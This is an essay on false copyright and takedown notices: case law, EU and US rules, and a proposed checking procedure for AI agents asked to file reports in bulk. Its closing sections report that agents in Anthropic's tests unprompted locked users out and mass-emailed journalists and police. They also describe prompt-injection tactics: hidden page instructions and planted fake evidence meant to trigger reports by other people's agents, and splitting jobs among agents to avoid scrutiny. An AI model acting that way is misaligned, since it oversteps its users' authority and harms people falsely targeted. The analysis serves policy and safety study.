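Critics of Diebold won an early case in a California court in 2004. Students and activists had published leaked emails about problems with the company's electronic voting machines, and Diebold used takedown notices to get them removed. The court found that publishing at least some of the emails was fair use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Court Holds Diebold Liable for Misleading DMCA Takedown Notices* (2004), a law firm's summary, explains that a sender was liable if it knew, or should have known, that it was making a material misrepresentation. The case cost Diebold $125,000, according to Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns*.

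Later that year the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states, adopted a more lenient test in *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America*. The film industry's trade body had complained about a website that advertised full-length films, but had not tried to download any of them. The court held that an honest belief in infringement was enough, even if a reasonable person would have checked.

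Loren (2011) compares section 512(f) to a car's brakes and finds "some serious slippage". Her examples include CBS, Fox and NBC, which got videos by John McCain's presidential campaign removed weeks before the 2008 election. The networks owned their footage, so if the campaign had sued, it would have had to show that they didn't believe their own position on fair use.

The best-known case on false notices, *Lenz v. Universal Music*, began in 2007 with a notice against a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, because the sender asserts that the law doesn't permit the use, and the law permits fair use. But the court kept the honest-belief test, so an owner who considers fair use and gets it badly wrong isn't liable, though one who only pretends to have considered it can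 be.

The 2015 opinion also called computer algorithms a "valid and good faith middle ground" for handling large amounts of content, according to *9th Circuit Sides With Fair Use in Dancing Baby Takedown Case* on Eric Goldman's blog. A program might, for instance, select videos whose picture and sound both matched one copyrighted work almost from beginning to end, and leave the rest for people to review.

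In March 2016 the court issued an amended opinion without that passage. According to Internet and Technology Law's *The Dancing Baby Returns*, the court also deleted statements that an owner's consideration of fair use need not be "searching or intensive" and that a good-faith belief doesn't require investigating the material. Fish & Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Issues Amended Opinion* confirms that the court kept the duty to consider fair use.

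*Lenz* leaves open whether software alone is an adequate way to consider fair use. People still cite the case as permission to automate, and Plagiarism Today reads it as allowing automated notices as long as the algorithm considers fair use in some way. That was a fair summary of the 2015 opinion, but the judges later removed the sentences that supported it, without saying that software alone is inadequate.

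The amended opinion did let a target sue without showing a financial loss. That helped Lenz, who had lost the use of a home video for a few weeks, but the parties settled without a trial in 2018, eleven years after the notice.

### Channel 781 and the unreasonable belief

A recent Massachusetts case shows how little consideration the law can require before someone sends a takedown notice. Channel 781, run by volunteer journalists in the city of Waltham, posts short clips of local government meetings on YouTube. Waltham Community Access Corporation (WCAC) records the meetings for the city's public-access television channel. In September 2023, WCAC sent YouTube three notices against fifteen of the clips. YouTube removed the clips and disabled the whole channel days before a local election (Gedlu, 2026, *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*). YouTube later restored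 the channel, and Channel 781 sued.

Before sending the notices, WCAC employee Chris Wangler read an email about fair use and watched a YouTube video on the subject. He told a colleague that some of Channel 781's short clips might qualify as fair use, but he thought those taken straight from WCAC's recordings, with no editing or commentary, did not. WCAC sent notices only against clips of that kind, to which Channel 781 had added little more than titles and captions.

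EFF, which represents Channel 781, argued that a belief has to be reasonable as well as honest. Wangler had given little or no weight to several points in the channel's favour:

- the clips were short compared with the recordings;
- the recordings showed factual public meetings, not creative work;
- nobody had shown that the clips harmed a market for them.

EFF also argued that WCAC failed even the honest-belief test. There was evidence that WCAC thought people generally needed its permission to reuse footage, and that it disliked people using its footage to criticise officials. The notices came shortly after Channel 781 posted a campaign statement by the mayor, which WCAC had put online by mistake.

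WCAC argued that liability depends only on what the sender believed. It said it had looked into fair use, applied what it learned and left alone the clips that seemed defensible. On August 18, 2026, the court agreed and ended the case without a trial. It held that Section 512(f) doesn't require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis", and that WCAC's alleged wish to censor was irrelevant because it had considered fair use. The court did not decide that the clips infringed, and it accepted that Wangler's analysis may have been deficient.

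The ruling follows fairly directly from *Rossi* and *Lenz*, and it is partly sensible, because Wangler was not a lawyer and few people who send notices are. Many honest senders will know less about fair use than he did after his video. But under the ruling, a sender benefits from learning just enough to have an opinion. Goldman predicted this after the 2015 *Lenz* opinion, imagining a sender who would testify to having considered fair use and decided it probably didn't apply. Goldman also partly blames the city, which let an outside contractor acquire copyright in its public meetings.

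EFF said in September that it planned to appeal to the First Circuit. That court isn't bound by the Ninth Circuit's decisions, so it could adopt a stricter rule for Massachusetts and the other places it covers.

### Why few targets sue

The honest-belief test doesn't protect people who forge backdated copies or impersonate reporters, because they know their claims are false. A court would have little trouble finding them liable if anyone could bring them before it. Plagiarism Today's *A Case of Actual Copyright Extortion* calls damages against such senders "largely academic", because most are probably abroad or nearly impossible to sue. Even Google couldn't get the two defendants in its 2023 lawsuit to appear. WCAC could be identified and sued, but it won because of what its employee believed.

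Suing is also risky. According to a headline on Goldman's blog, one 512(f) plaintiff had to pay the other side $91,000.

Some plaintiffs do win. *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes one such case, a dispute between two companies over an Amazon listing. An appeals court later upheld the result. The trial court found that the sender's November 19, 2018 notices broke the law but that earlier ones did not, because the sender did not yet have the required intent. A target may therefore strengthen a future case by writing to the sender to explain exactly why the notice is wrong, because it will then be harder for the sender to repeat the claim and call it an honest mistake.

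The Copyright Claims Board, which hears misrepresentation claims as well as infringement claims, is a cheaper option. A claimant pays $40 to file and another $60 if the case proceeds, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *CASE Act Report*. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) announced that people had filed more than 1,700 claims of all kinds by February 2026.

But the Copyright Claims Board can't hear claims against anyone outside the United States, and the sender of a false notice can end the case by opting out within 60 days. The Board's *I Want to File a Misrepresentation Claim* tells claimants to have the respondent's name and address ready, which rules out most of the fake reporters and shell companies described earlier. The Board also has to apply section 512(f), so the claimant still has to prove that the sender knew the notice was false.

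Someone who wants to silence a critic can use the Board too. In *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges*, an EFF article, Trendacosta (2026) presents the Board as part of a new attack on free expression and says that a target can opt out, at least "in theory". A small publisher who mistakes the papers for spam and misses the deadline could face an award of up to $30,000. On YouTube, a claimant can also answer an American uploader's counter-notice with a $40 Board claim instead of a federal lawsuit.

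The Board has safeguards against this. It screens every claim before the claimant can serve it, and it sends the respondent its own notice about opting out. If the respondent still doesn't answer, the Board must examine the evidence and consider defences such as fair use before making an award. The Illusion of More's *Where Are All the Trolls at the CCB?*, which defends the Board, adds that claims per year are limited and that abusers face possible fines and a one-year ban. It argues that these measures make the Board too expensive for trolls. They would do less to stop someone who files only one claim.

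### When software sends the notice

Suppose a gambling company hires a vendor to find copies of its adverts, and the vendor's program sends a notice against a news report that shows four seconds of an advert. The company never saw the report, the vendor never considered whether the clip was fair use, and the employee whose signature is on the notice set up the account a year ago. All three can truthfully say that they didn't know the claim was wrong.

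Plagiarism Today, whose author runs a takedown service staffed by people, points out that a human still has to sign the notice, so in theory the signer is liable. It argues that in practice AI gives the signer "a level of plausible deniability", because they can say that they set the system up as well as they could and never meant to send a false notice.

The most useful case so far is the one before Judge Holcomb. Okularity, which worked for three celebrity-photo agencies, used software to search social media for their pictures. It sent Instagram 48 notices against the magazine *Paper*, and Instagram disabled the magazine's account. Okularity then offered to settle for $1 million. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *512(f) Claim Against Robo-Notice Sender Can Proceed* (2020), the company let notices accumulate until a platform disabled an account, and only then contacted the owner.

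*Paper*'s publisher, ENTTech, sued the vendor, all three agencies and an individual named Jon Nicolini. The notices contained several paragraphs on fair use that were identical for every photograph. The defendants replied that Nicolini had reviewed each image himself, and produced a spreadsheet that they said proved it. They also considered the magazine a plain infringer with no plausible fair use defence.

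Holcomb said it was a new question whether a target could sue over a notice that contained a fair use analysis. He let the claim go ahead against all the defendants, because whether anyone had really considered fair use was a question of fact. He dismissed a separate racketeering claim. The ruling shows that hiring a vendor doesn't automatically get a client out of the case, but it doesn't establish who is liable when software sends a bad notice, because he was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue.

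ENTTech could point to the repeated paragraphs as a sign that nobody had thought about the individual pictures. A language model could write a different analysis for every notice, with details of the image, which would make it much harder for a judge to tell from the notices alone whether a person had looked at any of the pictures. The vendor's logs would then become the main evidence.

If no person reviewed the material, the target's best argument is that the notice is false on its face, because the sender claims a good-faith belief that the law doesn't permit the use and nobody formed that belief. Judge Milan Smith argued something close to this in his partial dissent from the 2015 *Lenz* opinion. Techdirt's *Big, Confusing Mess Of A Fair Use Decision Over DMCA Takedowns* summarises his view as being that calling something infringing without any fair use analysis is itself a misrepresentation.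 The majority's rule gives the same result if the sender knows that neither a person nor a program considered fair use. A vendor would answer that its program did consider fair use, for example by ignoring short clips, and that the vendor honestly trusted the program.

That answer gets weaker each time someone tells the vendor about a mistake. In October 2025 a Florida court rejected a seller's claim of good faith as "willful blindness" after a copyright owner sued him over a false counter-notice. He had sworn that Shopify removed his book listing by mistake, although he had relied entirely on his suppliers' word that the books were legitimate. If courts treated vendors the same way, a company couldn't claim good faith if it kept trusting its program after hosts had repeatedly reported the program's mistakes.

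Software can get ownership wrong as well as fair use. Gault investigated Media Nov's ownership claim on Samantha Shokin's recording. If that claim was an honest software error, Shokin would have no case under current law for the time she spent trying to reach a human being.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union relies more on duties for platforms than on lawsuits against senders of false notices. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers every kind of illegal content, not only copyright infringement.

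Article 16 requires the sender of a notice to explain why the material is illegal and give its exact location. Senders normally also have to give their name and email address, and state that they believe in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete. A notice makes the host legally aware of illegal material only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. In principle, a European host can therefore leave up a disputed article with less risk than an American host that ignores a complete DMCA notice.

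Article 17 requires the host to tell the user what it restricted, on what ground, whether a notice prompted the decision and whether it used automation. The host names the notice's sender only if that is strictly necessary. The duty also covers suspended accounts and posts that a platform makes less visible, so it would help people who lose an account to mass reporting and would otherwise never learn why.

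Except on small platforms, users then have at least six months to appeal for free, and the platform can't leave decisions on appeals to software alone. They can also go to an independent dispute body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. In practice, these rights depend on the forms that platforms provide. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users explain their side or attach evidence when they appealed.

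Article 23 is the rule aimed directly at false notices. It requires platforms to warn anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices, and then to suspend them for a reasonable period. Under the Act's preamble, a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see that it is unfounded without any real analysis. The notices against Press Gazette would probably qualify, since each named an original that had nothing to do with the story, but a notice that cited a good backdated copy would not. A sender who uses a new name each time would also escape the rule, because the platform's records would never show that one person had sent frequent notices.

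Platforms have to publish how many senders they suspend under Article 23. That figure can show whether a platform uses the rule, but not how many false notices it receives. A platform may report no suspensions because its users are honest or because it isn't checking for false notices.

The Act has two larger gaps for people targeted by false notices. It protects users in the EU, so it does little for journalists in Albania, Serbia or Azerbaijan. Its drafters also wrote these duties for hosts and platforms, and left the legal status of search engines to be decided case by case. A publisher whose article Google delists may therefore not have the same right to reasons and an appeal as someone whose post Facebook removes.

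People also cite the Act to demand the removal of allegedly defamatory posts. Automattic, which receives such demands, thinks the Act and the GDPR have unintentionally given some people a way to curb free expression. The company notifies users of complaints against them unless the law forbids doing so. Some of the posts may well have been defamatory. Someone a blog falsely accuses of a crime needs a way to complain, and the Act gives them one that doesn't depend on owning a copyright.

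### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, the newest American removal law, has almost none of these protections for the person who posted the material. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and it covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the deadline.

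A request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the sender believes in good faith that the person shown didn't consent. The sender doesn't have to swear an oath. The Act has no counter-notice and no equivalent of section 512(f). A platform can be penalized for keeping an image, but the Act protects it if it removes lawful material in good faith.

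Fast removal is justified for real victims. A counter-notice process modelled on the DMCA could put an intimate image back online within two weeks unless the victim sued, which would be cruel. A better safeguard would let the uploader appeal while the image stays hidden.

The main danger to journalism comes from platforms that automate removals to meet the deadline, without human review. Some political material is also close to what the Act covers, such as a satirical nude of a politician or a report about explicit photographs that an official sent. Critics of the law often cite Trump's statement to Congress in March 2025 that he would use it himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or reject, so misuse could remain hidden for a long time.

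### Proposals for reform

EFF wants Congress to make senders liable for beliefs that are honest but unreasonable, which would roughly restore the *Diebold* standard. It has also criticised the NO FAKES bill, which would create a right to control digital imitations of one's voice and likeness, enforced through a weaker version of the DMCA's notice system. EFF says that under the bill a speaker would have to go to court within 14 days to defend a removed post, whereas under the DMCA the claimant has to sue. A platform that kept an unauthorised imitation online would face $5,000 for every copy made, transmitted or displayed. Few platforms would risk such penalties to keep a user's parody online, even though the bill would cap them at $1 million for a platform that could prove in court that it had reasonably believed the material was lawful.

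The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in its 2020 study of section 512 that the system had tilted against copyright owners. EFF (2020) replied with examples of abuse, including a complaint by an unknown copyright holder against a Trump campaign video and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's use of the DMCA against a critic.

The copyright owners' most serious objection to a reasonableness test is that it would burden people with little money. A photographer who finds her picture in a news story has to guess whether the use is fair, and judges themselves disagree on that question. If a court later found her guess unreasonable, she could owe the publisher's legal fees, which might be many times what the picture was worth. Many photographers would stop sending notices, while a large studio would have a lawyer approve each type of notice and keep sending them.

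Congress could meet much of that objection by applying the stricter test only to companies that send notices in bulk or for a fee. Such a company can afford to check its notices, and it chooses how much of the work to leave to software. Congress could also require it to record what it checked before sending each notice, which would settle disputes like the one over Nicolini's spreadsheet. The stricter test would still not apply to WCAC, which sent three notices on its own behalf.

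None of these changes would work against senders who use invented names. In such cases, letting courts order the quick restoration of removed material without identifying the sender would help more than allowing larger claims for damages.

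## How should an AI agent handle a request to file reports at scale?

Courts deal with a false notice months or years after someone sends it, if at all. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser or email, could stop a false notice before it is sent, because the user has to tell it what to report and often explains why. But a photographer who has found her pictures on 400 websites and a company that wants to suppress criticism may ask for help in nearly the same words.

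### Developers' rules

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, prohibits customers from using agents to bulk report "people, users, or content through abuse reporting systems" (*Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*).

Read literally, the rule covers all reports, whether true or false. It would stop an agent from reporting 200 accounts that posted the same death threat. Anthropic probably didn't intend that, since the rule appears under the heading "scaled abuse", alongside click farming and attacks that overwhelm servers. It's also unclear whether a copyright form counts as an abuse reporting system. The page is undated, and the ban doesn't appear in Anthropic's main document, the *Usage Policy*. The current version of that policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

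That policy does rule out many of the tactics used against critics. Customers may not use Claude to:

- run fake media outlets or pose as real people to mislead others, as senders of backdated copies often do;
- falsify government documents, which would include a forged police order;
- misrepresent professional credentials, as fake law firms do;
- coordinate the harassment of a person or group.

Anthropic also forbids customers to "Analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". An agent that searched for posts to list in a ministry's takedown order would break this rule even if the order were genuine. Ordinary content moderation is exempt, and Anthropic can agree to different terms with some government customers. The rule doesn't cover requests from a company that wants its critics' pages removed, so an agent has to judge those by the bans on deception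 and harassment.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, don't mention bulk reports. They prohibit harassment, defamation, spam, impersonation and interference with people's exercise of their human rights. The most relevant rule for takedown notices bans automating high-stakes actions without human review, including "submissions" that materially affect a person's rights in legal matters. A copyright notice seems to qualify, because it can get someone's work removed and contribute to the loss of their account. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a person has to review each notice or can approve a whole batch.

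Anthropic similarly requires a qualified person to review legal documents that its products prepare for an individual before that individual signs or files them. A qualified person has relevant training or experience, and a licence where the law requires one. This seems to cover copyright notices and the counter-notices critics use to defend themselves. A photographer who has sent notices for years might be qualified to review her own. If she needed a lawyer, the rule would remove much of the benefit of AI for people who can't afford one. Anthropic exempts tasks that carry out a decision someone has already made, which may cover an agent that files notices against pages she has chosen herself.

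These policies are rules for customers. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a separate document, the Model Spec. It added principles for agents in September 2025, after releasing an agent that could act on a user's behalf, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to agree with the user on the limits of a task, including when to stop and ask for approval. Within those limits, they should prefer actions that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption, including to people other than the user. Filing a false notice goes against this guidance because it is hard to reverse and disrupts the person it targets.

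One example in the 2025 Spec resembles many takedown requests. A user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should refuse to help with the signature but suggest ways to appeal the insurer's decision or get help from the hospital's billing department.

OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent, and published the new version on October 29, 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions revised guidance on side effects, so some of the 2025 wording may no longer apply. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious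 answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A request to report hundreds of pages is often a difficult case.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which publicly describes what Anthropic wants Claude to be like. Some models that Anthropic builds for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

### Whether agents follow the rules

A written rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will refuse. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) gave agents 110 malicious tasks in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, along with simulated tools to carry them out. Leading models of the time complied with many of the requests even without a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. Those models are long out of date. The tasks were also openly malicious, whereas a request to file false notices can look entirely legitimate.

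A better test for this problem would use matched pairs of requests. For example, in one request, a reporter asks the agent to file notices against 20 sites that copied her article. The other request has the same wording, but domain records show that the website hosting her supposed original was registered years after the 20 articles appeared. Researchers would count both the false requests the agent carried out and the honest ones it refused or delayed, because counting only refusals of false requests would give a perfect score to an agent that refused everyone.

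### Help, check or leave it to the platforms

One view is that an agent should help unless the user is obviously abusing it, because honest victims need bulk tools. At ten minutes a notice, the photographer would need about 67 hours to report 400 pages by hand. Large publishers already use companies such as Link-Busters to do this. An agent that turned her away would barely reduce the total number of notices, and she would still have worse tools than a publisher. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI also told models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. Most people who ask for this help probably have a real complaint.

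Abuse is rarely obvious from the request. Someone who has copied a critic's article and backdated the copy will ask for the same thing as a reporter whose article really was copied. The target isn't in the conversation to object, so an agent that gives the user the benefit of the doubt is assuming the target is at fault without hearing their side.

A stricter agent would file each report only after checking the item and getting a person's approval. A notice is an accusation, and a program can't form the good-faith belief that American copyright law requires of the sender. Checking is also quick now, since an agent can open 400 pages during a lunch break. Even a brief check would have caught Enforcity's notices to WordPress.com, none of which pointed to infringing material.

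Having the user approve each notice catches honest mistakes and settles who is responsible, but it does less good than checking the notices. At 20 seconds each, 400 approvals would take more than two hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that too many confirmations could get users into the habit of approving everything. A user who is lying will also approve his own false notices, so catching the lie takes an independent check.

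The third view is that platforms should make the decision. They can see a sender's record and other complaints about the same page, while an agent has little beyond the user's story. Refusals may also achieve nothing if abusers move to another model, such as an open-weight one that no developer can monitor. The campaign against Japan's future prime minister apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

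That is a good reason not to rely on refusals alone, but it doesn't justify filing whatever a user asks for. By the same argument, no platform would need to check notices, since a sender whom Google rejects can always try the web host or the registrar. Many would-be abusers are also less determined than a state agency. A restaurant owner furious about a review may drop the idea once an agent explains that the notice would be false.

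Agents also see evidence of a user's motive that platforms don't. A user may tell an agent that an article has to disappear before a funding round, but the platform will see just the finished notice, which will mention only copyright.

Checking every item is the best starting point, because it is little trouble for an honest user and the agent may be the only one who knows the motive. How closely a person has to review each item should depend on how much harm a mistake or a delay would do.

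### A proposed procedure

The procedure below is the author's own proposal, not any developer's rule. Before filing anything, the agent would work through five questions:

1. **Who is complaining, and with what authority?** The user might own the work, appear in the image or represent someone who does. The agent can ask for simple evidence, such as an original photo file or a contract.
2. **Has the agent inspected each item?** It opens every page and confirms that the material is there.
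3. **Is the stated ground the real one?** A complaint about copyright may really be about the text around a photograph.
4. **Are the targets linked by infringement or by criticism?** The agent looks at what the pages on the list have in common.
5. **Does the user want to file under several identities?** This includes borrowed names, spare accounts and invented companies.

The agent can find the real reason for a complaint by asking what would satisfy the user. If a company objects to its photograph appearing in a news article, the agent can ask whether using a different picture would resolve the complaint. If the company would still want the article gone, its real objection is to the article. Its copyright claim may still be valid, but the agent then has reason to look more closely at fair use and to have a person decide.

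An agent can learn as much about a request from the targets the user left out as from those on the list. Suppose a company's product photograph appears on 300 shops, fan pages and blogs, and the company wants notices sent only to the four that criticise the product. The company is probably using the photograph as a pretext to suppress criticism. An agent can find the other 296 with one image search, which a platform reviewing four separate notices is unlikely to run.

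An AI agent should nearly always stop the job if it is asked to file under several identities. Someone with a true complaint can make it under one name, or anonymously where the platform allows that. A law firm may file for many clients, but it should name the right client on each notice.

Users can lie in answer to any of these questions, but some checks, such as looking at domain records and web archives, don't depend on their answers. False answers also leave a record, which could help the target prove in a later lawsuit that the sender knew the claim was untrue.

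After working through the questions, the agent can:

- file the items that pass;
- narrow the request by dropping the items that don't;
- draft a notice for a person to check and sign;
- decline, and offer a lawful alternative such as a public reply, a correction request or a referral to a lawyer.

Many requests will need more than one of these approaches. The agent can file reports itself in clear cases where a mistake would be easy to undo. If a report depends on a judgment about fair use or defamation, the agent should draft it and pass it to a person. For a US copyright notice, a person should sign and take the oath even if the agent submits the form.

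The agent also has to be open about what it did. If it pretended to file a notice, or quietly wrote a bad one, a real victim would keep waiting for help that wasn't coming. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells models to be explicit when they can't carry out an instruction.

### Four requests

Suppose the photographer gives the agent 400 links found by an image-search program. She also supplies her original files and a list of customers who have bought licences. The agent opens every page and sorts the links, with results that might look like this:

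| What the agent finds | Links | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies on shops and scraper sites | 310 | Files notices once she has approved the list and signed |
| Dead pages, or pages without her picture | 40 | Drops them |
| Sites that may have a licence | 30 | Asks her to check her records |
| News reports, reviews and parodies | 20 | Shows her each one, explains fair use and drafts notices only if she wants to go ahead |

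She can approve the 310 as a group because the same facts apply to all of them. The agent could file ten first and wait for the replies. If several hosts reject the notices for the same reason, the agent has found a mistake before repeating it in the other 300. For some of the 20, an invoice may suit her better than a removal, since a newspaper that used her picture without permission can still pay for it.

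A firm that wants 60 bad reviews removed has a much weaker case. It doesn't own the copyright in its customers' reviews, and a harsh opinion usually breaks no law or platform rule. But some of the reviews may be fake, so the agent shouldn't dismiss the whole request. Suppose three reviews give an employee's home address or threaten her, and nine match no customer in the firm's records. The agent can report the three straight away.

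For the nine, the agent can draft a report that says only that the firm can't find a matching customer. It shouldn't call them frauds, because a reviewer may have used a nickname or eaten a meal that somebody else paid for.

The other 48 reviews appear to be genuine, and the agent should decline to report them. It could help the firm reply to them, or identify the recurring complaint and fix its cause. If a review makes a damaging factual claim that the firm can disprove, a lawyer could advise on defamation. If the firm suggests copying the reviews to a new website with earlier dates, the agent should stop work on all 60 reviews.

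Speed matters most to a person whose intimate images are on 200 sites. The agent should ask whether she is the person shown or acts for that person, and whether the person shown consented to publication. One approval should cover all the reports, so that she doesn't have to look at the images 200 times. The agent can check for itself that each page shows them. If a link leads to a news article without the images, the agent should leave it out and ask her about it.

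The agent also has to choose how to request removal from each site. On platforms that the Take It Down Act covers, a request under the Act is fast and doesn't depend on who owns the copyright. A copyright notice is an option only if she owns the copyright, and it may reveal her name to the person who posted the image. Some of the 200 sites may be run by people who would use her details to harass or extort her, so the agent should ask her before giving her name to an unknown operator. It could send requests to search engines and web hosts first.

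Somebody could abuse this faster route, for instance by posing as an adult performer to get her paid videos taken down. She would lose income until the platforms corrected the mistake. That harm is real, but usually smaller than the harm of leaving a victim's images online for weeks. Taken literally, Anthropic's ban on bulk reports might stop a Claude agent from helping the victim at all. Anthropic could fix that by limiting the ban to false or abusive reports.

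The hardest of these requests comes from a group that wants to report 150 accounts it calls hateful. The group may be right about every account, but "hateful" is the group's own judgment, and each platform has its own definition. The agent should ask for the specific posts and compare each with the platform's rule. It should also read the conversation around each post, because a person may quote a slur to object to it, and an insult may be a reply to something worse.

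Politics can bias that judgement. The agent can guard against this by swapping the groups involved and asking whether the same words would still break the rule. If a post passes when aimed at one religion but fails when aimed at another, the agent is applying its own preferences or the group's.

Suppose 35 of the accounts have posts that clearly break the rules. The agent could prepare one documented report on each account. It shouldn't send the same report from 40 members' accounts, because the other 39 copies would add no evidence and would make one agent's judgment look like 40 independent complaints. Members who have read a post can report it themselves. The wording of Anthropic's ban clearly covers this request, so a Claude agent should probably only prepare the evidence and leave all the filing to the members.

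### Jobs split among several agents

A user can divide the work so that no agent sees the whole request. One agent collects pages that mention a company, another writes the complaints, and a third fills in the forms. Each task looks harmless by itself. The user may have no bad motive, since people also commonly split up large jobs to finish them faster.

In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI required an agent to have authorisation before creating other agents to help it. All of them had to stay within the limits agreed with the user and stop if the user told them to. Any limit on the number of notices has to apply to the whole job, because ten agents that each file 40 notices file 400 in total.

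The procedure above would also need a record attached to each item, showing who is complaining, on what grounds, and who approved the notice. The agent that submits the form should still open the page itself. If it relies on the first agent's summary and that agent misread the page, the mistake will reach the platform uncorrected.

No such record will exist if the user copies text by hand between agents from different companies. The last agent sees only 40 finished notices and an instruction to file them. It can still open the 40 pages they target and ask who the complainant is. If it gets no sensible answer, it should return the notices without filing them. Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other tools, so splitting up the work wouldn't excuse a user under its policy.

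A site's owner could hide instructions in a page, directing visiting agents to skip it or to report a rival instead. Under the 2025 Spec, text that an agent finds on a website is information and has no authority as an instruction unless the user grants it.

### Agents that report people unprompted

An agent may also come across apparent fraud, infringement or hate speech while doing an unrelated task. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI told its models not to act "as an enforcer of laws or morality", and gave whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. OpenAI does report some users itself. Its automated monitoring looks for possible policy violations, and after human review the company may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material that it detects to the authorities.

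In tests, agents have sometimes reported people without being asked. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes simulated cases in which users were involved in serious wrongdoing. When the model had access to a command line and its instructions encouraged it to take initiative, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement in bulk. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if an agent had incomplete or misleading information.

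Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, staged various kinds of misconduct for different models to discover. Some model families contacted outsiders far more often than others. Models did so more when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less when the assigned task was more complex or they had other obvious ways to respond. An agent's decision to report someone can therefore depend on an instruction unrelated to the evidence.

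A serious argument for letting agents report is that an agent may be the only witness to a crime, and most people would think badly of an accountant who noticed a fraud and kept quiet. But an accountant knows the company and can make enquiries, while an agent may have only the files in front of it. Agents also work on a much larger scale. If they handled ten million tasks a day and wrongly saw a violation in one in 10,000, they would file 1,000 false reports a day without anyone intending harm.

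An attacker could exploit other people's agents by planting a fabricated screenshot of a critic's "threats" in web pages or emails that the agents were likely to read. Any reports that followed would come from real accounts, so a platform that looked for fake ones would find none. The accounts' owners would never have heard of the attacker and might not know that their agents had filed anything.

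An agent that notices something serious can tell its user, refuse to continue and explain where to report it. If the user is the suspected wrongdoer, this may achieve nothing, and some real crimes will go unreported. That drawback is acceptable for posts that might break a platform's rules, because other people can see the posts and report them.
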